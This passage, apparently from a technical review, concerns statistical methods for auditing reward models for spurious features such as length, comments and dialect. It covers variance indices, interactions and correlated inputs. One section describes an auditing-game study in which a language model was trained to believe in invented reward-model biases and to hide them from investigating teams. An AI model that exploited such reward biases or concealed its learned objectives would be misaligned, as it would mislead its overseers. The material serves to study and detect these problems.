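Studies of language models show how large the noise can be. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) asked five models about 15 outcomes using five measuring instruments, and repeated everything five times. Differences between repetitions made up 31.1% of the variance. Preferences that a model kept across instruments made up only 2.7%, and preferences that depended on the instrument made up 18.6%, which a single run could not have separated from the noise. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) suggests at least 20 to 30 responses for most combinations before treating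 their averages as exact. With fewer, it recommends a statistical model that pulls noisy averages towards the overall mean. *SafetyRepro* (2026), which divides the variance of scores on alignment benchmarks, reports both raw shares that add up to 100% and a version corrected for error. The corrected version is the better guide to whether a weak feature matters.

Edits that fail to change a feature as intended can distort the estimates more than noise does. Suppose each feature independently has the opposite of its recorded value in one text in ten. The estimated first-order index of length falls from 0.167 to 0.107, and the estimated interaction between formatting and tone falls from 0.167 to 0.068. The interaction falls more because its estimate depends on both features being recorded correctly.

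The variance missing from these figures can show up in the total indices. If the auditor writes every text from scratch, corresponding texts in A and Aᵢ may differ in quality by mistake, and the Jansen formula counts that difference as an effect of feature i. With errors in one text in ten for each of the four features, a fifth feature that has no effect would get a total index of 0.40. The auditor can largely avoid this by editing each text in A to make the corresponding text in Aᵢ, so that any mistakes in the other features are in both texts and cancel.

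Off-target changes can instead inflate the variance attributed to a feature, because squaring the effect magnifies its bias. In the earlier example, a rewriter that added a list along with confidence raised the estimated effect from 0.5 to 0.9 points, which would make the variance attributed to confidence 3.2 times too large.

### What a share of variance hides

Changing +0.5L to −0.5L in the toy reward leaves every index the same, although the reward model now penalises length instead of rewarding it. Because a share of variance shows neither the sign nor the scale of an effect, auditors should also report the average effect in points.

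Squaring also exaggerates the differences between features. Switching an answer from bad to good changes the toy reward by 2 points and switching it from short to long changes it by 1 point, so length has half the effect of quality. But length's share of the variance is only a quarter of quality's, and a developer who sees 17% against 67% might think that length hardly matters.

Rare features are the most serious case. Suppose a certain phrase occurs in one answer in a thousand and raises the reward by 5 points. It adds only 0.025 to the variance, so its index is 1.6%. Yet a policy that learned to use the phrase would gain 2.5 times as much reward as from turning a bad answer into a good one. An auditor who suspects a rare feature should therefore insert it into texts and measure its effect directly.

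### The nearest published audit

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have computed Sobol' indices for a language reward model's score. The evidence on how the method performs with text comes from related systems. Jourdan (2024), in *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues*, used Sobol' indices to rank the concepts inside a text classifier, in order to remove those that reveal a sensitive attribute such as gender. *A Mechanism and Optimization Study on the Impact of Information Density* (2026) applied Morris's method and Sobol' indices to models that find names in text. Information density was the most influential structural feature under both methods.

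The closest work to an audit of spurious features is by Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*. They tested whether language models' decisions depend on gender or race, in four simulated tasks:

- deciding on a conviction or a death sentence when the only evidence is a transcript of something the defendant said
- rating 1,000 German loan applicants as good or bad credit risks
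- deciding on university admission from grades, activities, recommendation letters and a first name
- answering questions from medical exams

Cyberey and colleagues mainly use steering. A language model represents a text as a long vector at each of its layers, and steering changes this vector while the model runs, without changing the prompt. They first find a direction that corresponds to a concept, such as feminine as opposed to masculine. They then remove the vector's existing component along this direction and add λ times a steering vector, for values of λ from −1 to 1. The slope of the model's output against λ is its sensitivity to the concept, and the model passes if the average slope is close enough to zero. As in a paired test, effects with opposite signs in different texts can cancel out in this average.

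This is a white-box audit because it needs access to the model's internals. The paper compares it with a black-box audit, which changes only the prompt. Both audits mostly found little bias in admissions and medicine, but their results often differed elsewhere. When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, Llama-3.1-8B gave women a probability of bad credit only 0.7 percentage points lower than it gave men. Steering gave a slope of −5.1 points. The slope depends on the scaling of the steering vector, so the two sizes are not directly comparable.

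Cyberey and colleagues checked whether steering had found a real dependence by replacing the stated gender with first names. The gap for Llama was 4.3 points with names used almost only for one sex, and 0.5 points when they included all but the most ambiguous names. This is good evidence that the prompts with a stated gender missed a dependence, although names can also suggest age or ethnicity.

Results on the judicial task were more mixed. For the conviction decisions of Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, one steering vector gave a slope of 19.7 points and another, derived from different texts, gave 4.6. But the two vectors agreed on the direction of the bias in all eight combinations of model and decision. The black-box audit signalled the defendant's race either through dialect or by stating it, and these two methods disagreed on the direction of the bias in five of the eight combinations.

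The study uses Sobol' indices in a supporting role, to check whether steering accidentally changes how a model uses other information. It computes first-order indices for the other inputs before and after the intervention. The results for the admissions task were as follows:

| Model | Grades | Letters, activities and university | Sum | Grades, with names | Grades, gender and race stated | Grades, with steering |
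|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.38–0.40 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.58–0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.48–0.49 |

Steering changed the index of grades by at most 0.05, so it left the models' use of grades largely intact, but adding names changed the index by at most 0.03. In credit scoring, steering had the smaller effect. It changed the leading indices by at most 0.01, while adding names changed them by up to 0.07.

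The sums in the table leave 28% to 49% of the variance unaccounted for. Only these four inputs varied in the baseline, so if they varied independently and the estimates are accurate, the rest of the variance must come from interactions. For example, a strong letter might help only applicants whose grades are high. Cyberey and colleagues did not report total or interaction indices, so we can't tell from their results which inputs interact.

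For the same reason, stable first-order indices do not prove that steering had no side effects. Replacing 0.5fs with 0.5fq in the toy reward would leave all four first-order indices unchanged, even though formatting would now interact with quality instead of tone.

In credit scoring, the five largest first-order indices add up to more than 1 for three of the four models (1.05, 1.12 and 1.15), which is impossible for independent inputs. The profiles came from a real dataset in which some variables, such as age and housing, are correlated. The paper acknowledges that the indices may not represent the effects of such variables accurately.

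Steering could in principle work on reward models too, since many of them have the same internal structure as language models. Xu and colleagues used steering to both raise and lower the scores given by language models acting as judges. But the method assumes that a feature corresponds to a single direction inside the model, and Cyberey and colleagues note that some features do not. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining the internals of reward models, reports that in two production reward models, a component's direct contribution to the reward did not predict how much the reward changed when researchers intervened on that component. Auditors should therefore measure the effects of interventions directly instead of inferring them from these contributions.

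## Features that act only in combination

A reward model may favour a feature only in one language, only on one topic, or only when the answer is wrong. The feature then interacts with something else in the prompt or the answer. Its average effect can be close to zero, as with lists in the toy reward.

Some interactions are desirable. A hedge should raise the reward for a wrong answer more than for a correct one. Agreeing with the user is good only when the user is right, so Fein and colleagues measured agreement separately for correct and incorrect suggestions. The auditor therefore has to decide in which combinations the reward should ignore a feature.

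Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found that the effect of dialect on the scores of ten reward models depended on topic. Each model scored the same correct answer to a reasoning problem twice, once with the problem in Standard American English and once with it in African American Vernacular English. On average, the answer scored 0.43 points higher with the standard version for algorithm problems and 0.14 points lower for planning problems. Two of the ten models showed no significant preference across all tasks combined, but Yang reports that every model's preference changed direction between tasks.

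These effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. The dialect was in the prompt rather than the answer, so the result matters mainly to developers who compare rewards across prompts. Testing the vocabulary alone would have been misleading. Single words or word fragments found only in dialect texts scored higher as standalone answers than those found only in standard English, the opposite of the preference seen on algorithm problems.

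### Comments in correct and buggy code

Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, tested every combination of two features, correctness and commenting, on a reward model for which they could check correctness mechanically. The model is a small one from the OpenAssistant project, built on DeBERTa. The texts are solutions to 353 problems from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with unit tests, which are small programs that check whether a solution works. For each problem, they built four solutions:

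1. They took the reference solution and confirmed that it passed the tests.
2. They made a buggy copy with one small change, such as < to ≤ or + to −, and kept it only if it failed the tests.
3. They added comments and a docstring, which is a description inside the function, to a copy of each.
4. They ran the tests again on the commented copies to confirm that nothing else had changed.

In the first version of the set, the program that made the buggy copies also tidied their layout, while the reference solutions kept their original layout. A classifier given only formatting could therefore partly distinguish buggy code from correct code. Weon and Kang fixed this by running every solution through the same tidying step, for the same reason that RATE compares two rewrites.

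In one problem, the task is to cube the numbers in a list. The terse correct solution scored −0.984, while a commented solution that wrongly computed fourth powers scored −0.955. Over all 353 problems, comments raised the reward by 0.083 points on correct code and 0.154 on buggy code. Correctness raised it by 0.158 points in terse code but only 0.087 in commented code. Adding comments to terse buggy code therefore raised the reward almost as much as correcting it did, and terse correct code outscored commented buggy code only 50.7% of the time. When the correct solution had the comments and the buggy one did not, the correct one scored higher 61.5% of the time.

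Weon and Kang do not divide the variance, but their averages are enough to do it. With each feature coded as +1 or −1, the coefficients are:

- format: (0.083 + 0.154)/4 = 0.059
- correctness: (0.158 + 0.087)/4 = 0.061
- interaction: (0.083 − 0.154)/4 = −0.018

Squaring the three effects and dividing each square by their total gives 46% for format, 50% for correctness and 4% for the interaction. These shares describe only the four average scores and leave out variation between problems. Although the interaction's share is only 4%, adding comments cuts the reward for correctness almost in half.

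The same calculation gives very different results for a larger reward model from the same family and for the original model on HumanEval, another set of programming problems.

| Reward model and problems | Effect of comments, correct code | Effect of comments, buggy code | Format | Correctness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, MBPP | +0.083 | +0.154 | 46% | 50% | 4% |
| Larger model, MBPP | −0.335 | −0.245 | 68% | 31% | 2% |
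| Base model, HumanEval | +1.241 | +1.238 | 99.9% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The larger model penalises comments instead of rewarding them. On HumanEval, the base model preferred commented buggy code to terse correct code 98.6% of the time, with almost no interaction. A small interaction share therefore does not mean a reward model is sound.

### The same edit on different problems

The averages also hide a much larger interaction between comments and the problem. For correct MBPP code, the 95% interval for the average effect of comments runs from 0.011 to 0.157 points. With 353 problems, this interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.70 points across problems, more than eight times the mean effect. If the effects are roughly normally distributed, comments lowered the score of about 45% of the correct solutions.

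Squaring the coefficients for each problem before averaging them, as the previous section recommends, raises format's share of the variance within problems from 46% to roughly 87%, judging by the widths of the published intervals. Most of that 87% comes from an effect of format that varies in size and direction from problem to problem.

The style of the comments matters too. A single comment line without a docstring lowered the reward by 0.227 points on correct code. Weon and Kang also tried three other styles:

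| Addition to correct code | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Docstring, inline comments and a closing comment (main test) | +0.083 |
| Docstring listing arguments and return value, with a comment before the function and one before the return | −0.159 |
| Comment at the end of each statement, no docstring | −1.150 |
| Docstring for the whole file and blank lines, no comments | −0.340 |

The additions in the first two rows have almost the same number of characters, lines and comments, but their effects have opposite signs. "Has comments" is too broad to be a single feature for this reward model, and an audit that used only one comment style would have been misleading.

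These differences also make a simple correction for length fail. Residualisation means predicting the reward from chosen surface features and subtracting the prediction. When Weon and Kang did this using a linear fit on length alone, the effect of the main docstring edit grew from 0.083 to 0.620 on correct code and from 0.154 to 0.682 on buggy code. They explain that one slope cannot fit a model that penalises a lone comment and rewards a docstring.

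Their figures also suggest that the slope came from differences between problems. The correction raised the score of the longer version, so the fitted line must slope downwards, with longer code scoring lower overall. But within a problem, the version with the docstring was both the longest and, on average, the highest scoring, so the downward slope must come from longer solutions receiving lower rewards across problems. This fits the finding that a correction that could only rise with length changed almost nothing. Centring the lengths and rewards within each problem would have avoided this error, but still could not have treated a lone comment and a docstring differently.

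A correction based on nine formatting features did better. The effect of comments fell to −0.041 on correct code and +0.035 on buggy code, with both intervals including zero. This removed the average effect, but the interaction (the gap between the two effects) stayed at about 0.07 points because the correction uses only formatting features and so subtracts almost the same amount from correct and buggy code. The correction also failed on other styles. Applied without refitting to the last style in the table, it increased the penalty from 0.340 to 0.695 points.

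The reward models in this audit are old and weak. On the same programs, three recent Claude models prompted as judges ranked the correct solution above the buggy one 83% to 98% of the time, and formatting explained none of the overall variation in their scores. That overall figure can miss an effect within individual problems, as it largely did for the larger OpenAssistant model. Still, the exact effects are probably a poor guide to current reward models, and the audit is more useful as a design to copy.

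### A bonus that applies only in German

The features that depend on context in the code audit were at least on the auditors' list. It is harder to find a bonus when nobody suspects the context. For an auditing game in 2025, Marks and colleagues invented 52 biases and trained a language model to believe that reward models have them. Teams of researchers then tried to discover what the model was hiding. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, reprint the list. The biases are fictional, but nearly all of them are conditional. Fifteen apply to one programming language and nine to one human language, and most of the others depend on the topic or the type of request. For example, the invented reward models:

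- prefer German answers that ask the user for a tip
- penalise French answers that ask the user questions
- prefer answers about sports that ask about the user's favourite teams
- prefer recipes that include chocolate, even when it doesn't belong
- prefer Spanish answers that contain a colour word

An auditor who tested the general feature "asks the user a question" would average bonuses from German and sports with penalties from French, and might find no overall effect.

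To see how much the standard measures would reveal, suppose that asking for a tip adds 1 point to German answers and nothing to any others. German answers make up 10% of the audit distribution, half of all answers in every language ask for a tip, and quality contributes a variance of 1 independently of both. With g = 1 for German answers, t = 1 for answers that ask for a tip, and 0 otherwise, the reward is

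R = q + gt

A paired test that starts from English answers gives an effect of exactly zero, however many answers it uses. Over the whole audit distribution, the average effect is 0.1 points. The total variance of the reward is 1.0475, with 1 from quality and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 from the bonus.

The expected reward rises by 0.1 when t goes from 0 to 1, which contributes 0.1² × 0.25 = 0.0025 to the variance and gives the tip request a first-order index of 0.24%. Its total index measures the variance that remains once the language and the quality are known. This variance is 0.25 in German answers and zero in the others, which averages 0.025, or 2.4% of the total variance. The total index is ten times the first-order index, which clearly indicates an interaction, but it is still small enough to overlook.

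| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average effect in English answers | 0 |
| Average effect in all answers | 0.1 points |
| First-order index, all answers | 0.24% |
| Total index, all answers | 2.4% |
| Average effect in German answers | 1 point |
| Share of variance in German answers | 20% |

Noise makes the effect even harder to detect. In the earlier example, accidental differences between rewrites added 0.125 to the variance behind every total index, five times the 0.025 the auditor is looking for here. Subtracting the noise with control edits removes the bias, but the estimate is still uncertain. With 500 prompts for the Jansen estimate and 500 control edits, the standard error is about 0.013, so the 95% interval just includes zero. About 50 of the same 500 prompts are in German, and a paired test on those alone estimates the effect at 1 point, with an interval of roughly 0.86 to 1.14.

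Shares of variance are therefore a poor way to find rare triggers, so an audit also needs separate results by group. The auditor should choose the groups in advance, for instance by language, topic, type of request and correctness, and sample enough prompts from each instead of relying on their natural frequencies. With just ten German prompts, the estimate of the 1-point effect would have a standard error of 0.16. To get a figure for the whole distribution as well, the auditor can weight the groups by their true frequencies.

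Testing many groups produces false alarms. If the feature has no effect in any of 20 independent groups, the chance that at least one test is significant at the 5% level is 64%. The auditor can use a stricter threshold, or repeat the test on new prompts for any group that stands out. Small effects in small groups will still go unnoticed.

No list of groups covers every possible condition, and the choice of texts also limits what an auditor can notice. Kocher and colleagues looked for traces of the invented biases by comparing a language model's next-word predictions before and after training. On English web text, the words whose scores had risen most often pointed to at least a third of the 52 biases, including the ones about chocolate and Kotlin code. On multilingual text, words for colours topped the list, which exposed the Spanish bias. Maths problems exposed a bias about expressing probabilities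 as odds. The experiment examined a language model's training rather than a reward model's scores, but an audit of rewards on English answers would miss a Spanish bias for the same reason.

### Testing only some of the combinations

A bonus can depend on several features at once, and the number of possible interactions grows quickly as more features are involved. Ten two-valued features have 45 possible interactions between pairs and 120 between triples. A fractional factorial design tests a carefully chosen subset of all feature combinations and assumes that most high-order interactions (those among many features) are negligible. Box and Hunter published a standard treatment of these designs in 1961. *TCARD* (2026) applies a related kind of two-level design to prompts for language models.

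Two different effects can look identical in the chosen texts, which statisticians call aliasing. Aliasing can cause serious errors in an audit of the toy reward R = q + 0.5L + 0.5fs. An auditor who wants to study length (L), format (f) and tone (s) with four texts instead of eight could choose either of two balanced halves of the full set. The table omits the contribution of quality (q).

| Half | Length | Format | Tone | Reward |
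|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Long | List | Confident | 1 |
| A | Long | Prose | Hedged | 1 |
| A | Short | List | Hedged | −1 |
| A | Short | Prose | Confident | −1 |
| B | Long | List | Hedged | 0 |
| B | Long | Prose | Confident | 0 |
| B | Short | List | Confident | 0 |
| B | Short | Prose | Hedged | 0 |

In half A, length seems to be worth 2 points, twice its true effect, and the other two features seem to have no effect. In half B, all four texts score the same, so the reward model seems to depend on none of the three features. Both results are wrong because fs equals L in half A and −L in half B, so the interaction adds to the effect of length in half A and cancels it in half B. An auditor who ran only one half could not detect the error from its scores.

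A larger fraction avoids this. For ten features, a standard design with 128 of the 1,024 texts separates all single-feature effects and pairwise interactions from one another, provided that interactions among three or more features are negligible. It also contains every combination of any four features equally often, so a bonus that requires up to four conditions at once will appear in at least 8 of the 128 texts, while one that requires five may not appear at all. Even when a bonus appears, the design may not be enough to identify exactly which interaction produced it.

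Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on how the features combine. Suppose a bonus of 1 point applies only when three features are all present, each in half of the texts. Adding any one of them then raises the average reward by 0.25 points, so the bonus shows up in the single-feature effects. An effect that reverses direction, such as 0.5fs, does not. A three-way version would not show up in any single-feature or pairwise effect estimated from the full set, and it could distort those effects when they are estimated from a fraction.

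Studies of language models offer some support for ignoring high-order interactions. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, masked different sets of words or image patches in an input and recorded how the model's output changed. When they removed one member at a time from the strongest interactions, more than 80% of the resulting smaller sets were also among the strongest effects, so strong high-order interactions usually came with strong lower-order ones. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to closely reproduce a model's output on all masked versions of an input.

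This evidence is indirect because none of the experiments tested a reward model, and they masked pieces of a single input, whereas an audit changes features such as tone across many prompts. Even if few interactions are strong, some of them could involve many features, since 3% of 1,023 possible effects is still about 31. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) gives theoretical conditions under which most interactions are negligible, but one condition is that interactions above a certain order have no effect, which is close to what the auditor needs to establish.

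*Change the Number, Change the Answer*, the balanced study of rating scales mentioned earlier, measures interactions in a setting closer to an audit. Changing the scale, for example by replacing 1–5 with −2 to +2, can move scores and switch texts between low, middle and high categories. The study divides the variance of the average distance that scores move and of the share of texts that switch.

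| Source of variation | Distance moved | Texts switching category |
|---|---|---|
| Scale design | 40.3% | 8.9% |
| Task | 29.7% | 58.9% |
| Model | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Prompting strategy | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Scale design with task | 15.8% | 16.0% |
| Scale design with model | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| Scale design with prompting strategy | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Other pairs | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Three- and four-way interactions | 6.1% | 10.3% |

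Interactions of all orders account for 27% of the variance in the first outcome and 31% in the second. The largest is between scale design and task. On continuous scales with negative numbers, the models put 47% to 52% of comments in the high-toxicity category, compared with 12% to 22% on scales without negative numbers. The models seem to have treated zero as "not toxic", even though it was the middle of the scale. A zero in the middle may cause less confusion for political leaning and sentiment because they have two opposite poles.

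A design that assumed there were no three- or four-way interactions would have ignored 6% to 10% of the variance. That may be acceptable for ranking the main influences, but it is much more than the 2.4% from the German tip request. These figures describe how much scores change between scales, not the scores themselves, so an auditor cannot use them to predict the share in a reward model.

A fraction is therefore reasonable for a first screening, or when people have to check every text and the full set would be too much work, but it is a poor basis for concluding that the reward ignores a feature. The auditor can make it safer by giving different prompts different fractions, so that the aliased effects differ between prompts. In the toy example, using halves A and B equally often gives the correct average length effect of 1 point. The auditor can also fit the reward with single-feature and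 pairwise effects, write texts for some of the combinations that the design left out, and compare their actual rewards with the predictions. If the errors are larger than control edits can explain, the interactions missing from the fit matter and the audit needs more combinations.

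## Features correlated with quality or with one another

Features tend to occur together in real answers. Longer answers are often more accurate, and answers with headings often contain lists. An auditor can remove these correlations by writing answers with every combination of features, but they remain in answers sampled from a policy and make Sobol' indices hard to interpret. A feature that the reward model ignores can have a large first-order index, and a feature that determines the reward by itself can have a total index close to zero.

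### Variance that belongs to no single feature

Take the first two terms of the toy reward, R = q + 0.5L, and let quality (q) and length (L) be normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The variance of the reward is then

Var(R) = 1 + 0.25 + ρ

If the features are independent, quality contributes 1 to the variance and length contributes 0.25. If ρ = 0.6, the variance rises from 1.25 to 1.85. The extra 0.6 comes from the covariance between the two features, so it can't be attributed to either one alone.

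An answer that is one unit longer is then also 0.6 units better on average, so the expected reward rises by 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 per unit of length. Length therefore explains 1.1² = 1.21 of the total variance of 1.85, a first-order index of 65%. The same calculation gives 91% for quality. The total indices are much smaller. Once the auditor knows the quality, 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 of the variance in length remains, so the total index of length is 0.25 · 0.64/1.85, or 9%. The total index of quality is 35%.

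The first-order indices add up to 157% and the total indices to 43%. The variance is 1.85, of which only quality can explain 0.64, only length can explain 0.16, and either could explain the remaining 1.05. The first-order indices count this 1.05 twice, and the total indices leave it out. Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021), in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, describe the same problem in linear regression, where some standard measures of importance count the overlap twice and others omit it.

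If longer answers tend to be worse, the loss of quality can cancel the direct effect of length on the reward. With ρ = −0.5, each extra unit of length adds 0.5 to the reward directly but comes with an average loss of 0.5 in quality. The first-order index of length is then zero, although length still raises the reward when quality is held fixed.

The Hoeffding–Sobol' decomposition fails for correlated features because its components are uncorrelated only if the features are independent. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) proves that a function of dependent features can still be split into components in exactly one way if no group of features completely determines another and the dependence between groups is not too close to perfect. A feature list that includes total length, number of steps and words per step violates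 the first condition, since any two of these determine the third.

This result splits the reward function, not its variance. For R = q + 0.5L, the components are q and 0.5L whatever the correlation between q and L. This gives the correct weights but doesn't assign the shared variance to either feature. The components are also hard to compute. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) notes that closed formulas exist only for independent inputs, and describes an algorithm that estimates the components from data with ensembles of decision trees.

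### An ignored feature with a large index

Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, give a simpler example with only one active feature. X₁ and X₂ are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation ρ, and the output equals X₁. The first-order indices are 1 for X₁ and ρ² for X₂, and the total indices are 1 − ρ² for X₁ and 0 for X₂.

| Correlation | First-order, X₁ (used) | First-order, X₂ (ignored) | Total, X₁ (used) | Total, X₂ (ignored) |
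|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.9025 | 0.0975 | 0 |

Suppose X₁ is quality and X₂ is length. The reward model is then perfect, but if quality and length have a correlation of 0.7, length has a first-order index of 0.49. An auditor who relied on this index would report a severe length bias that does not exist.

Now suppose that X₁ is length, X₂ is quality, and the reward depends only on length. At a correlation of 0.95, quality has a first-order index of 0.90 and length has a total index below 0.10. An auditor might approve the reward model based on these figures. The total index of length is small because it measures only the variation in reward that remains when quality is fixed, and answers of the same quality hardly differ in length.

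A reward model can depend on a feature whose total index is exactly zero. Iooss and Prieur explain that a zero total index means the output can be written as a function of the other features. If length and quality were perfectly correlated, the reward could be written in terms of either one, so both total indices would be zero.

### Four indices instead of two

Mara and Tarantola proposed in 2012 to calculate each feature's first-order and total indices twice, once with the effects of correlation and once without. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues, 2021) uses these four indices to study whether algorithms depend on sensitive attributes such as sex or race.

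The method replaces the correlated features with independent ones. In the example above, X₂ can be written as ρX₁ + √(1 − ρ²)·Z, where Z is the part of X₂ that X₁ does not predict. The reward is then a function of X₁ and Z, which are independent, so the ordinary Sobol' indices apply. These indices attribute the effect of whatever X₁ and X₂ share to the feature the method starts with, which here is X₁.

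With more features, the auditor puts them in order and replaces each one with the part that the earlier ones do not predict. A feature's full indices come from placing it first, where it keeps all its correlations, and its independent indices come from placing it last, where it keeps only the part that no other feature predicts.

| Index of feature i | Definition, before division by Var(R) | Includes correlation | Includes interactions |
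|---|---|---|---|
| Full first-order | Var(E[R given Xᵢ]) | Yes | No |
| Full total | E[Var(R given the parts of the other features that Xᵢ does not predict)] | Yes | Yes |
| Independent first-order | Var(E[R given the part of Xᵢ that the others do not predict]) | No | No |
| Independent total | E[Var(R given all other features)] | No | Yes |

The ordinary first-order index is the full version, and the ordinary total index is the independent version. For correlated features, the first-order index therefore includes effects shared through correlation but excludes interactions, while the total index does the reverse. The first-order index can then be larger than the total index.

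Bénesse and colleagues distinguish three ways a feature can influence an output: directly, through a correlated feature (which they call "bouncing"), or jointly with another feature. The table gives the indices of X₁ in an example of each, where the features have mean 0 and variance 1.

| Influence of X₁ | Reward | Full first-order | Full total | Independent first-order | Independent total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
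| Direct | X₁ + X₂, independent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Through a correlated feature | X₂, correlation 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint | X₁X₂, independent | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A gap between full and independent indices therefore points to correlation, and a gap between first-order and total indices points to interactions. In a simulation by Bénesse and colleagues, the output was 0.7X + 0.3S, where S is the sensitive attribute. With independent features, all four indices of S were about 0.16. With a correlation of 0.5, the full indices of S rose to 0.53 and the independent ones fell to 0.09, although the weight of S was still 0.3.

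The paper wrongly states that a full index is never smaller than its independent counterpart, and that a full total index of zero rules out any influence of the feature, direct or through other features. The reward R = q + 0.5L with ρ = −0.5 is a counterexample to both claims. Both full indices of length are zero because the bonus for length exactly offsets the lower quality of long answers, while both independent indices are 0.25. Auditors should therefore not conclude from the full indices alone that the reward model ignores a feature.

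### Fairness criteria as audit criteria

Bénesse and colleagues also show that several standard definitions of fairness amount to requiring a particular sensitivity index to be zero. Their definitions concern people, but they carry over to reward models if a spurious feature takes the place of the sensitive attribute. For length, they become:

| Fairness criterion | Version for a reward model | Index that should be zero |
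|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Long and short answers get the same reward on average | Full first-order index |
| No disparate treatment | Length makes no difference when every other listed feature is the same | Independent total index |
| Equality of odds | Length makes no difference among answers of the same true quality | Index of length given quality |
| No disparate mistreatment | The reward model is wrong equally often about long and short answers | Full first-order index of the error |

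Statistical parity is the wrong requirement for length. If longer answers are better, a perfect reward model violates it, and a model could satisfy it only by penalising length. Statistical parity makes more sense for a feature that should have no relation to quality, such as the author's claimed demographic group.

Avoiding disparate treatment is closer to what an auditor wants, but a reward model can meet this criterion by relying on a proxy. Bénesse and colleagues studied the Adult dataset, which records the incomes of 48,842 people, and found that sex influenced an income classifier largely through other variables, so removing sex from the inputs would not make the predictions fair. Similarly, a reward model that gives higher scores to responses with more paragraphs would have an independent total index of zero for word count, provided that both features are on the list.

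One remedy is to calculate a single total index for word count, sentence count and paragraph count as a group. This index is the share of the reward's variance that remains when the auditor knows every feature outside the group. If the reward depends only on the number of paragraphs, and the group is independent of everything else, the index is 1. The auditor has to decide which features belong in the group. Coverage of the question also correlates with length, but it should be left out because a reward model should respond to it.

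Equality of odds avoids some of these decisions by comparing answers of the same quality, but it requires an accurate measure of quality. Suppose the reward equals true quality, length has a correlation of 0.7 with quality, and half of the variance in the human ratings is noise. Among answers with the same rating, the longer ones are still better on average, so length appears to explain 16% of the reward's variance even though the reward model ignores it. The psychiatrists' ratings described earlier were considerably noisier than the ratings in this example.

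Testing for disparate mistreatment can reveal problems that the scores alone do not. Bénesse and colleagues used data on 7,214 people to analyse COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Race had almost no influence on the risk score, but it did influence the error, which is the difference between the score and what happened over the next two years. To run this test for length on a reward model, an auditor can compare how often the model picks the wrong answer when the better one is shorter and when the better one is longer.

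### Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects

An auditor can divide the whole variance into one share per feature instead of reporting four indices for each. Shapley effects do this with a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing what a group of players earns together. Let c(u) = Var(E[R | X_u])/Var(R), the share of the variance in R explained by knowing the features in the set u. A feature's Shapley effect is the average increase in c when that feature is added to u, taken over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time.

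Shapley effects are never negative and always add up to 1. If the features are independent, they split the variance from each interaction equally among the features involved. In the original toy reward, the Shapley effects are 0.667 for quality, 0.167 for length, and 0.083 each for formatting and tone. With two features, each feature's Shapley effect is the average of its first-order and total indices, whether or not the features are correlated.

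In Iooss and Prieur's example, the ignored feature therefore has a Shapley effect of ρ²/2, which is 0.245 at a correlation of 0.7 and 0.45 at 0.95. Other researchers have named this result "Shapley's joke". A large Shapley effect does not prove that the reward model uses a feature. A small one can also mislead if the list of features contains near-duplicates. If the reward depends only on word count, and the auditor lists the numbers of words, characters, sentences and lines as four almost perfectly correlated features, each gets a share of about a quarter.

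Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, propose a division that gives an ignored feature exactly zero. Proportional marginal effects also add up to 1, but they start from the total indices and divide the shared variance in proportion to them instead of equally. For two features with total indices T₁ and T₂, the formula is

PMEᵢ = Tᵢ / (T₁ + T₂)

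In Iooss and Prieur's example, T₂ = 0, so X₁ gets 1 and X₂ gets 0 unless the two are perfectly correlated. The next table shows the value each method assigns to length in the reward R = q + 0.5L.

| Correlation of length and quality | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect | Proportional marginal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
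| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The proportional marginal effect stays constant here because the correlation multiplies both features' total indices by the same factor. This does not hold for every reward function. Herin and colleagues found that proportional marginal effects generally separate correlated features more sharply than Shapley effects do. In a simulated robot arm with eight inputs, proportional marginal effects attributed 48% of the variance to the length of the first segment, compared with 35% for Shapley effects, and ranked the angle of the second segment second instead of third.

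Both methods require a lot of computation because they need an index for every non-empty set of features, which means 2^d − 1 indices for d features, or 1,023 for ten. The auditor must also be able to sample some features given the values of the others, or approximate this by finding similar answers in the data. Once the auditor has the indices, they can calculate both kinds of effect without further scoring.

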